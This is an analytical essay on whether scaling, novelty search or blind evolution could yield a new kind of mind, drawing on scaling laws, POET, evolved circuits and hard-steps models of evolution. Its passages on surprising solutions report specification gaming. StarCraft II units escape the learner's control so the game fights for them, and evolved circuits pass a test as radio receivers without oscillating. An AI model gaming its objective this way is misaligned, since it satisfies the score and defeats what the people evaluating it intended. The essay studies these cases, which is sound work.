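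Fossils cannot settle the matter, and the species that would help most are extinct. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), another reply to Penn and colleagues, argues that the gap between human and animal minds looks abrupt only because all our close relatives have died out. It also argues that it is premature to attribute the whole gap to one trait.

Even if capacity mattered, it was not enough by itself. Calvin describes Joseph, an 11-year-old deaf boy who had never been exposed to fluent sign language. He could sort and use things but seemed unable to plan or consider possibilities. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* found that sequences of marks from about 40,000 years ago may have required as much information capacity as the earliest forerunners of cuneiform, which people began to use some 35,000 years later. If so, people had the capacity long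 before they developed writing.

The similarity of human and ape brains does not show that enlarging any other design would work. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) uses a comparison with rocket cars to criticise a related argument about clever and less clever humans. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may be as slow as an early motor car and look much like a fast rocket car. It can be fixed in an afternoon only because somebody has already designed a rocket car. Similarly, human evolution enlarged a primate brain that was already good at fitting in more neurons, and a rodent brain would have been a much worse starting point.

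### Scaling laws

Researchers can change the size of an artificial neural network while keeping its design the same. Such a network consists of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections, which are its parameters. A language model begins by learning to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how bad its predictions are. If it gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/8, its loss on that piece is 3 bits.

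In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues described scaling laws, by which loss falls predictably as networks, data and computing power grow. With the best division between network size and data, loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent, and halving it would take about a million times as much.

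Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the laws in 2022. They fitted the loss of a network with N parameters, trained on D pieces of text, to this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third shrinks as the data grow, but the first remains however large both become. Earlier developers had made their networks too large for the amount of text they used. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a network of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. It outperformed a network of 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion pieces, though both took about the same computing power to train. So even in the research that drew attention to size, a better method improved results without more computing power.

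### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A scaling law predicts a network's loss, but doesn't directly predict what the network will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. If new abilities appeared this way, size alone might eventually produce a new kind of mind.

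Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, *p*¹⁰ rises from 0.1 percent to 11, 35 and 90 percent. Giving credit for each correct digit therefore shows steady improvement where counting only perfect answers shows a jump. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

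This explains the jumps without making them unimportant, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. It also shows how a difference of degree can become a difference in kind. With 200 steps instead of ten, a system that gets half of them right would need about 10⁶⁰ attempts to complete the task once. A system that gets 99 percent right would need about seven. The first could not feasibly make up the difference with time or copies. (If it could check each step before going on, it would need only about 400 tries, so the gap also depends on the test.)

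More recent work suggests that steady change and sudden breakthroughs can occur together. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained networks of the same size from different random starting points. On some tasks, certain networks learned a skill and others did not, with few in between. The chance of learning the skill rose steadily with size, but a series with only one network at each size could still show a sudden jump. On this account, greater size sometimes helps by making training more likely to find a solution.

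*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks and 179 AI models on a single scale. In its statistical model, a score depends on the difference between a system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The score stays near zero while the test is far too hard, rises quickly once the system is capable enough to solve some of it, and then levels off. A steady rise in general capability therefore produces a series of apparently sudden successes. The statistical model fits the results fairly well, but reducing each system to one number would tend to hide a new kind of ability. Some Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted at coding and worse than predicted on a test that uses images.

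### How much came from computing power

The same scale lets Ho and colleagues separate the contribution of computing power from that of better methods. They write a model's capability as

C = *k* · ln F + *b*

where F is the number of operations used in training and *b* represents the quality of the method. They estimated *k* from families of models that share a method but differ in size, and got 0.168. Tenfold computing power would then add about 0.39 units of capability. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To achieve that with computing power alone, developers would need about 26 times as much every year.

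Progress needed less computing power than it otherwise would have, because methods, which here include training data, also improved. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, and that with fixed computing power, progress would have been about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total. The estimate is very uncertain, since results for the three families of models ranged from no reduction to a 50-fold one. The share of progress due to better methods could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

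Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90 percent, starting in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Ho and colleagues found a similar change, though their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

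Figures from the companies support the same conclusion. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan also warns that the loss from the first stage of training does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists some examples from OpenAI.

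| Model | Loss after the first stage of training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but the reasoning models o1 and o3 have higher capability scores. Part of their advantage comes from taking extra time on each problem, which does not count towards a qualitative step. The table shows that how developers use computing power can matter more than how well the first stage of training went. It doesn't show that methods alone can produce higher scores, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power.

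### What more neurons might add

Neural networks already match people at many tasks, but it is still unclear what a brain far larger than a human one could do. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram starts from a limit that applies to every brain. Many processes are computationally irreducible, which means that in general the only way to learn their outcome is to run them step by step. Brains get by because even these processes have some regularities that allow shortcuts. Wolfram suggests that a bigger brain could keep more of these shortcuts in mind.

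A system with more computing power might also have more concepts. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while artificial networks can already have millions of internal patterns that act somewhat like concepts, most of which humans have no word for. Wolfram doubts that all of these patterns would be useful, since people can combine words and pass them on, but a pattern may matter only at one place in one network. More working memory could allow more deeply nested sentences or a richer form of language.

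Some of what a bigger brain could do would only extend what people already do, since they can invent new words, write down long sentences and learn shortcuts that others have found. A bigger brain would be a new kind of mind only if it used shortcuts that people could neither find nor learn. Wolfram gives no reason to think that size guarantees this, and he expects that people could still discuss such a mind in general terms. Larger brains also have drawbacks. *Evolution of the human brain*, a review of the limits on brain size, points out that a brain's capacity depends on its architecture and on how long signals take to travel.

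### Paying for a search

Premise 3 can mean that computing power does not itself amount to a new kind of mind. That is true by definition for a finished mind, but doubtful for a larger mind that learns from the start. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, growth within a suitable design produced the step to human intelligence, and growth within some other design might produce another such step. But the design itself had to change if Penn and colleagues are right. In artificial networks, greater size can turn near-certain failure into success, but most of the tests in these studies measure abilities that people already have.

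More computing power does help people search for a new kind of mind, so the premise is false if it means otherwise. More computing power allows more attempts. If each training run has a 2 percent chance of finding a rare solution, 100 runs have an 87 percent chance of finding it at least once. Researchers also use computing power to test new methods, which is why Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent gains. With each better method, later experiments need less computing power.

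Defenders of blind search also have to accept that computing power matters, because an evolutionary search on computers would need a great deal of it to run its many trials. But how much more computing power would help depends on how the search works. Levin's search, which has almost no guidance, would gain very little from even an enormous increase. A search in which each success shows where to look next could get much further with the same increase.

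## What blindness adds to a search

More computing power does little for a search with almost no guidance, but blind search has two advantages, and the case for premise 4 rests on them. It needs no description of what it will find, and false clues cannot mislead it. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied both advantages, though the most successful experiments combine blind search with a good deal of guidance.

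### Campbell's thesis

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge, from the evolution of eyes to a scientist's new theory, depends on blind variation and selective retention. His reasoning is close to Meno's paradox. People who go beyond what they know can't know what they will find, so their attempts must be blind. Any good guidance they have comes from something they or others learned earlier.

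As with the thief who counts through a lock's codes in order, "blind" did not have to mean random. Campbell did not borrow the idea from Darwin either. According to *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), a history of the theory by its most prominent defender in psychology, Campbell drew on older writers such as Alexander Bain, whose book appeared in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. (Darwin bought Bain's book on a friend's advice and never read it.)

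Many psychologists objected that human ideas are at least partly sighted. Robert Sternberg, for example, held that knowledge strongly directs creative thought, and later called the theory a "conventional religious faith". Defenders' standard reply, given in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, is that people usually have some idea of what will work, but that these expectations come from remembering what succeeded in earlier trial and error. This may be true, but it does little to support the argument for blind search. It implies only that a directed search needs blind search somewhere in its past, and evolution and human history have already supplied that. A thief who listens for a lock's clicks still saves thousands of tries today, even if people first learned to do so by blind trial and error.

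The word "blind" can also be defined too broadly. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail* disputes a reading of Campbell in which even a program that follows rules of thumb is blind, to the extent that its rules might be wrong. On that reading, Turing's experimenter also searches blindly, because any diagnosis of a machine's weakness could be mistaken. Campbell's thesis then becomes hard to deny, but it no longer rules out directed search.

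### Degrees of blindness

Simonton came to think that nobody in the dispute had defined its terms. "Not even Campbell!", add the slides for *Creative Problem Solving as Campbellian BVSR* (2015). *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) therefore describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *p*, is the probability that the person comes up with the idea straight away. The second, *u*, is how useful it turns out to be. When Thomas Edison looked for a lamp filament, a material had to meet several requirements, and many candidates failed at least one. The third, *v*, is how much the person already knew about the idea's usefulness. Sightedness and creativity are then

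s = *p* · *u* · *v*

c = (1 − *p*) · *u* · (1 − *v*)

An idea that was unlikely to occur to anyone (*p* = 0.1), proved very useful (*u* = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (*v* = 0.5) scores 0.41 for creativity but only 0.045 for sightedness.

The formulas make it almost impossible for an idea to score high for both creativity and sightedness. An idea that scores 0.81 for creativity, for instance, cannot score above 0.01 for sightedness. Simonton acknowledges that the theory follows from this definition of creativity. The measure is therefore no evidence about how people make discoveries, because the definition rules out a high creativity score for a well-informed discovery.

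The measure is also a poor guide to how long a search will take. Suppose a problem has a million possible answers, and an expert has a one in ten chance of thinking of the right one on each try. The expert will need about ten tries, while a random guesser will need about a million. Yet the expert's sightedness cannot exceed 0.1, so the expert's search is nearly blind on Simonton's scale.

Simonton once derived a testable prediction. If creators cannot tell in advance which of their works will succeed, those who produce more should have more successes, but not a higher success rate. Several later studies challenged this prediction. Simonton now regards it as a departure from Campbell's theory, which was about individual thoughts rather than finished works.

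### Clues that point the wrong way

Blindness has a clearer advantage when the guidance is bad. Suppose the maker of a four-dial lock rigs it so that every dial clicks at 5, although the code is 7777. A thief who follows the clicks soon reaches 5555 and then gets stuck, because every further turn loses a click. A deaf thief who counts up from 0000 opens the lock on the 7,778th try.

Computer scientists call this deception. An objective is deceptive if it rewards designs that lead away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate it with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. On a fitness landscape, a deceptive objective leads the search up a small hill and leaves it there, separated from a higher hill by a valley.

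Lehman and Stanley suggest that the more ambitious the goal, the more likely deception becomes, because nobody can say which stepping stones lead to it. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to breed a higher kind of mind by rewarding higher test scores, because the highest-scoring early candidates might have no better descendants. However, deception doesn't defeat every searcher who uses clues. A clever thief would stop trusting the clicks after noticing that 5555 fails to open the lock.

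### Robots in a maze

Lehman and Stanley proposed that a search could avoid deception by ignoring its goal and rewarding whatever is new. They compared this method, called novelty search, with ordinary evolutionary search on the task of finding a robot that could navigate a simulated maze.

The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four that showed roughly where the goal was. A neural network turned these readings into commands to turn and move. The search started with very small networks and changed them at random, sometimes adding neurons or connections. In the ordinary version, a robot's score was

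f = *b* − *d*

where *d* was the straight-line distance between its final position and the goal, and *b* was a constant that kept the score positive. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot could score well by driving into one. In the harder maze, the search had to pass through robots with much lower scores before it could find one that reached the goal.

Novelty search scored a robot by how far its behaviour was from that of other robots, where "behaviour" meant only its final position. The score was

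ρ(x) = (1/*k*) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest final positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier discoveries, and "dist" is the squared distance. With *k* = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122. Once many robots have visited a dead end, stopping there earns almost nothing, and the search favours robots that go somewhere else.

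As a further comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran a version that selected robots at random. They ran each version 40 times on each maze.

| How the search selected robots | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| By novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| By closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| At random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

Even on the medium maze, novelty search was three times faster, testing about 18,000 robots on average, compared with about 56,000 for the ordinary search. It also did better with a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. In 15 seconds its robots covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 for robots selected for distance. Selecting for distance tends to reward robots that fall as far forward as possible, which does not lead to walking.

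These results support ignoring the goal, but they don't show that variation should be blind. The random changes to the networks were equally blind in all three versions, which differed only in which robots they kept. Random selection used the least information and failed in nine tenths of its runs on the hard maze. Novelty search succeeded because it used a different kind of information, a record of where earlier robots had been.

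The ordinary search also had a poor objective. Measuring the distance to the goal along the corridors would have removed most of the deception, but that requires a map, and nobody has a map of possible minds.

### Deciding what counts as new

Novelty search isn't wholly blind, because somebody has to choose how to describe behaviour. A robot's final position is a good description when the goal is a place. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in very different parts of the maze counted as similar, so the search missed useful stepping stones.

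Novelty search can also fail when useless new behaviours are easy to find. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that robots could drive off into open space. A robot could then count as new just by stopping at a different empty spot, without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs and the ordinary search in 2. The number of possible behaviours seems to matter less. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position at 200 moments, which takes 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze without a significant loss of speed. They suggest that starting with small networks helped, because simple networks can't produce most of the endless ways to wander aimlessly.

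A search for new minds can very easily find useless novelty. A program can keep printing strings of random digits that no earlier program has printed. Lehman and Stanley recognised a small version of this problem. If novelty search continues after a robot reaches the goal, it can produce ever more complex networks that merely make the robot stop in slightly different places.

Novelty search also had to check every robot against the goal to know when to stop, though it didn't need to measure progress. A search for new kinds of mind would also need such a test, because finding everything new is no use if nobody can tell which of it is intelligent. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

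### Obstacle courses that evolve

The maze stayed the same during each run, but in nature the problems change along with the solutions. For example, leaves at the top of a tree were a problem that giraffes evolved to solve. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built an open-ended search that generates new problems while learning to solve them.

POET pairs obstacle courses with simulated two-legged walkers. It starts with flat ground and a walker whose network has random settings, then repeats three operations.

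1. It makes new courses by randomly changing courses that a walker can already nearly complete. It keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard, and gives priority to the most unusual.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries the walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a walker if a visitor does better.

The courses soon had wide gaps, high stumps and very rough ground. Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. A walker needed a score of 230 to pass, but the best scores from direct training ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so the new ones learned to move forward a little and then stand still in front of the first serious obstacle.

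A fairer comparison was with a curriculum, a series of courses that started with flat ground and became steadily more like the target. The curriculum was given as much training as POET had used to reach the same course. It often solved courses at the easiest of three difficulty levels, but couldn't match POET at the two harder ones.

The exchange of walkers was essential, since POET solved no courses at the hardest level in three further runs without it. One exchange shows why. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without standing up, because nothing on that course forced it to stand. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand and jump. When that copy returned to the flat course, it walked upright and eventually scored 349, while the original reached only 309 with the same amount of further training.

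This is good evidence for stepping stones but weak evidence for blindness, because POET mixes blind variation with directed search. It varies its courses largely at random, but it trains a walker by testing 512 slightly altered copies and moving the walker's settings towards those that scored best, which amounts to estimating a gradient. It also rejects unsuitable courses and picks replacement walkers by their scores.

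The comparison also favoured POET, because Wang and colleagues chose the test courses from those it had already solved. POET never had to solve a course that someone else had chosen, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it might not be able to. It also couldn't invent new types of obstacle, because people had specified all the types in advance. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), says that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

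### The evolved radio

A search with a fixed objective can still find something no designer was looking for. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. Bird and Layzell wanted 25,000 cycles a second without capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. The search controlled a board of switches that could connect ten transistors in many ways, and it tested every design as a real circuit.

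At first no circuit oscillated, so selection had no basis for preferring one over another. The researchers therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs then produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without generating a steady wave themselves. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the metal tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. These signals were steady enough to score well because the score covered only two thousandths of a second.

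The episode supports premise 4, because the search reached a radio receiver without any description of one. People could already design such a device, since they had been building radios for a century. The result was also a misleading pass, like Clever Hans, because the circuits satisfied the score without doing the job. Other circuits did oscillate, but some of them stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron.

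Bird and Layzell think a simulation could hardly have produced the radio. Whoever writes a simulation has to decide which parts of the world can affect a circuit, and nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room. If Bird and Layzell are right, an evolutionary search inside a computer lacks one of nature's main sources of novelty, the freedom to use anything that happens to be there.

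Such surprises are common. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which evolutionary programs baffled the people who wrote them. But *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with 26 more cases, reports similar surprises from methods that follow gradients. Teams of units in the war game StarCraft II learned to leave the area where the learning program controlled them, so that the game's own software took over and fought the battle. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that some players thought its operator had made a mistake, and it went on to win the game.

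In another of their cases, a program had to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. It learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations and wait until some other creature looked like the Oracle. Earlier programs had never found this trick. This one had more guidance, because a language model had helped shape its rewards. So surprising solutions don't come only from blind search, and better guidance may even produce more of them.

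### The case against objectives

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman turned these findings into a general claim. They argued that objectives work well for modest goals, but that people rarely achieve anything very ambitious by aiming at it, because the stepping stones don't resemble the goal. They advised people to follow whatever seems interesting instead. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) had already suggested that searching for a fixed objective "may ultimately limit what can be achieved".

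Much of the idea came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing one of 15 variations. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* recounts how Stanley was breeding an alien face when its round eyes moved lower and began to look like wheels, and a few generations later the picture had become a sports car. Nearly all the other interesting pictures on the site also had ancestors that looked like something else. When Brian Woolley and Stanley later set such pictures as the target of a search, the same algorithm failed to reproduce them.

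Stanley also applies the principle to history, arguing that if a visitor from the future had persuaded the developers of vacuum tubes to work on laptops instead, the world would have neither. Similarly, human intelligence depends on left-right symmetry, which evolved in ancestors like flatworms long before human intelligence existed.

Like Mandelbrot's work on fractals, these examples are strong evidence against fixed long-range plans but weak evidence for blind search. Stanley found the car because he recognised wheels and changed his aim. The developers of vacuum tubes knew a good deal about electricity and wanted better tubes. The claim counts against premise 2 as much as for premise 4, because it suggests people can reach things they could not describe when they set out.

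A similar mixture succeeded with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that most learning programs had failed at because it gives points so rarely. A program called Go-Explore kept a list of the situations it had reached. It repeatedly returned to one of them, tried random moves from there and added any new situations to the list. Go-Explore eventually beat the human record. Its moves were blind, but its designers had defined a situation as the player's location and the objects the player was carrying.

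Lehman and Stanley also draw on a disputed view in biology, which could change premise 4's claim about evolution. Some biologists think that life became more complex mainly through drift, and that strong selection can limit complexity by removing any departure from a design that already works. On this view, nature resembles a loose novelty search in which almost anything that can reproduce may stay. Lehman and Stanley note that there is no evidence that evolution actually searches for novelty.

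### Two papers from 2026

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places known systems that process information, from single cells to people working with AI, on three maps. One map arranges systems without nerve cells by the complexity of their spatial structure, computation and development. All three maps have crowded regions separated by large gaps, which Solé and colleagues attribute to accidents of evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of current design. They don't regard the forms of cognition missing from the map of systems without nerve cells as impossible, which gives some support to premise 1. However, positions on that map are only relative, so the size of a gap has no exact meaning.

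The paper offers much less support for the claim that only evolution can reach new kinds of mind. In billions of years, evolution has used only a narrow range of workable designs. Solé and colleagues look to synthetic and hybrid systems, which people partly design, to fill the gaps. One of their examples is a slime mould that finds short routes between pieces of food. The mould does the exploring, but an experimenter builds the maze that makes its growth useful.

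*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) makes a more direct case for blind search under the name "OMEGA Shift". The proposal would replace gradient training with a population of small units that change at random and compete for a limited supply of computational energy. Units that process information efficiently would survive, and the rest would dissolve. Zare argues that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without a designed objective, and that units with no reward to maximise could not cheat to get one.

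This probably doesn't remove the problem. Zare concedes that the energy rule is "a designed selection criterion", but says it measures a unit's ability to survive, not its success at a human goal. Units then couldn't game a human goal, but only because they wouldn't be given one. The rule wouldn't make the survivors intelligent, any more than natural selection has made bacteria intelligent. The evolved radio also shows that selection can exploit physical details that a test's designers overlooked.

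Zare's framework is also theoretical. It predicts that abilities such as reasoning by analogy would emerge, but earlier artificial worlds give reason for caution. Tierra was a world from the early 1990s in which self-copying programs competed for computing resources and parasites evolved. Zare cites it as evidence that evolution is as creative in computers as in nature, but Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and similar worlds all eventually struggled to produce anything new.

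Zare expects arms races between units to keep evolution going. In practice, according to Lehman and Stanley, such races often settle at a mediocre level or go in circles, and sometimes one side gets so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from it. An experimenter would then normally change the conditions, which brings back some of the human direction Zare wants to do without.

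## What the evolution of human intelligence shows

Like premise 4, Zare's case for blind search relies on the fact that evolution produced human minds. This proves that blind search can work, but it doesn't establish how often it works, how long it usually takes or what resources repeating it would require. Anyone who hopes to reach a further step the same way needs to know all three.

### Asking only the winners

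Our existence tells us little about how likely human-level intelligence is to evolve. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses two cases to explain this observation selection effect. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, the people on any planet where it did evolve will look back and find that evolution produced their ancestors, because observers can only find themselves where observers arose.

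The physicist Brandon Carter made this argument about the origin of life in 1983. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if the evidence is more likely under the first. Anyone who asks how easily life starts must live on a planet with life, whether it starts easily or hardly ever. The probability of finding life on our own planet is therefore 1 under both hypotheses, so finding it favours neither.

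In *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), Whitmire objects that the probability that life began on Earth is 1 only because people already know it did. Whitmire argues that before then, Earth was like any other lifeless planet of its type, so it can represent them all. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts this objection but adds that Earth is still a single data point. The objection is also doubtful, because nobody picked Earth before life began there. People study Earth because they live on it, and nobody lives on the planets where life failed to start.

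Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a fair coin decides how many people wake up in numbered rooms, ten if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and one of them finds that she is in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random sample of all observers. Her probability of being in room 7 is 1/10 after heads and 1/1,000 after tails, so the coin almost certainly landed heads. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times likelier than heads before she looks at her room number, so the two effects cancel out and heads and tails end up equally likely.

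Under the self-indication assumption, it is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times likelier that intelligence evolves easily than that it evolves very rarely, even before we consider fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) multiply the probability that a particular person exists by the probability of being that person among all observers. A larger population raises the first probability and lowers the second, so population size doesn't affect the product. They conclude that life could be very rare even though it started early on Earth.

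### Crows and octopuses

The selection effect can hide how hard something is to evolve only if observers need it. They don't need echolocation, for example. If it evolves on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers, and both seem equally likely at first, finding it on Earth makes the higher figure 100 times likelier than the lower one. Observers need intelligence to evolve only among their own ancestors, so if it also evolved in other lineages, that is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve.

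Shulman and Bostrom take cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, as evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to complex learning did not require extraordinary luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

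This evidence is limited, though, because an octopus's brain may work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program cannot be extended to other subjects. The wormlike ancestor may also have had some lucky feature that all its descendants inherited. Eyes, for instance, evolved many times, but they all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had.

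No crow or octopus has evolved anything like human intelligence, and the gap between them and humans is the closest evolutionary precedent for a further qualitative step. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans may have prevented other species from evolving similar intelligence by taking over the niche and driving competitors to extinction. In that case, an intelligent species would usually find itself alone even if the last steps to its level of intelligence were easy to evolve.

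### The hard-steps model

The dates of past changes provide another clue. Carter called a step hard if it is unlikely to happen in the available time. Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) illustrates this with dice. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in only a few.

Suppose intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence on a planet that stays habitable for a time T. Most planets never complete the series, but the few that do will have observers. Because each hard step has the same tiny chance of happening in any given year, the dates of the steps on successful planets are like *n* points scattered at random between 0 and T. These points divide the period into *n* + 1 gaps, including the one between the last step and the end. No gap is expected to be longer than the others, so each lasts T/(*n* + 1) on average.

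This formula does not depend on how hard each step is. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagined a burglar with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly every burglar fails, but one who succeeds might take about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but nobody could tell from the other three times that the last lock is a hundred times harder than the third.

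Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, apply the model to Earth. They assume the planet became habitable 4.5 billion years ago and will stay habitable for another billion, so T is 5.5 billion years. On average, the last of *n* steps comes at T × *n*/(*n* + 1). Humans appeared after 4.5 billion years, which gives *n* = 4.5, and they settle on five steps. The average gap between steps is then 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years.

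| Candidate step | Average date in the model (billions of years after the start) | Lingam and Loeb's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Complex cells (eukaryotes) | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Complex many-celled life | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Humans | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Lingam and Loeb were looking for five important changes about 0.9 billion years apart, and their date for photosynthesis is near the middle of estimates that range from 3.8 to 1.9 billion years ago. The model predicts equal gaps only on average, so the dates on any one planet should be fairly irregular. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) dates the same five steps and finds gaps of 0.5 to 1.4 billion years.

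The estimated number of hard steps also depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter first assumed a total of 10 billion years, which is consistent with only one or two hard steps. His candidates were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", according to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026).

The model does make a very long series of hard steps unlikely. The chance that the last of *n* steps happens by time *t* is (*t*/T)ⁿ. If there were seven steps and 1.1 billion years remain, about a fifth of planets with intelligent life would have produced it as early as Earth did. With 100 steps, only about three in ten billion would have.

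Shulman and Bostrom also infer that probably at most one hard step has happened since humans and chimpanzees separated, about six million years ago. If humans were the last of five hard steps, the chance that any of the other four fell within the same six million years is about half a percent. This inference is weaker if disasters often undo earlier progress. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall show in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that hard steps can then bunch together, so the usual method undercounts them.

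The dates of the steps reveal little about how hard they were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues started from very broad assumptions about the rates of several transitions and concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

### A planet that was not ready

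Carter assumed that nothing about the planet would have delayed an easy step for billions of years, but Mills and colleagues (2025) think that a lack of oxygen did. Judging by the highest human settlements, people can live permanently only where there is at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen. Oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9 percent of its history. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen, though they needed much less. On this account, humans appeared late because Earth could not support them earlier, and there may have been no hard steps.

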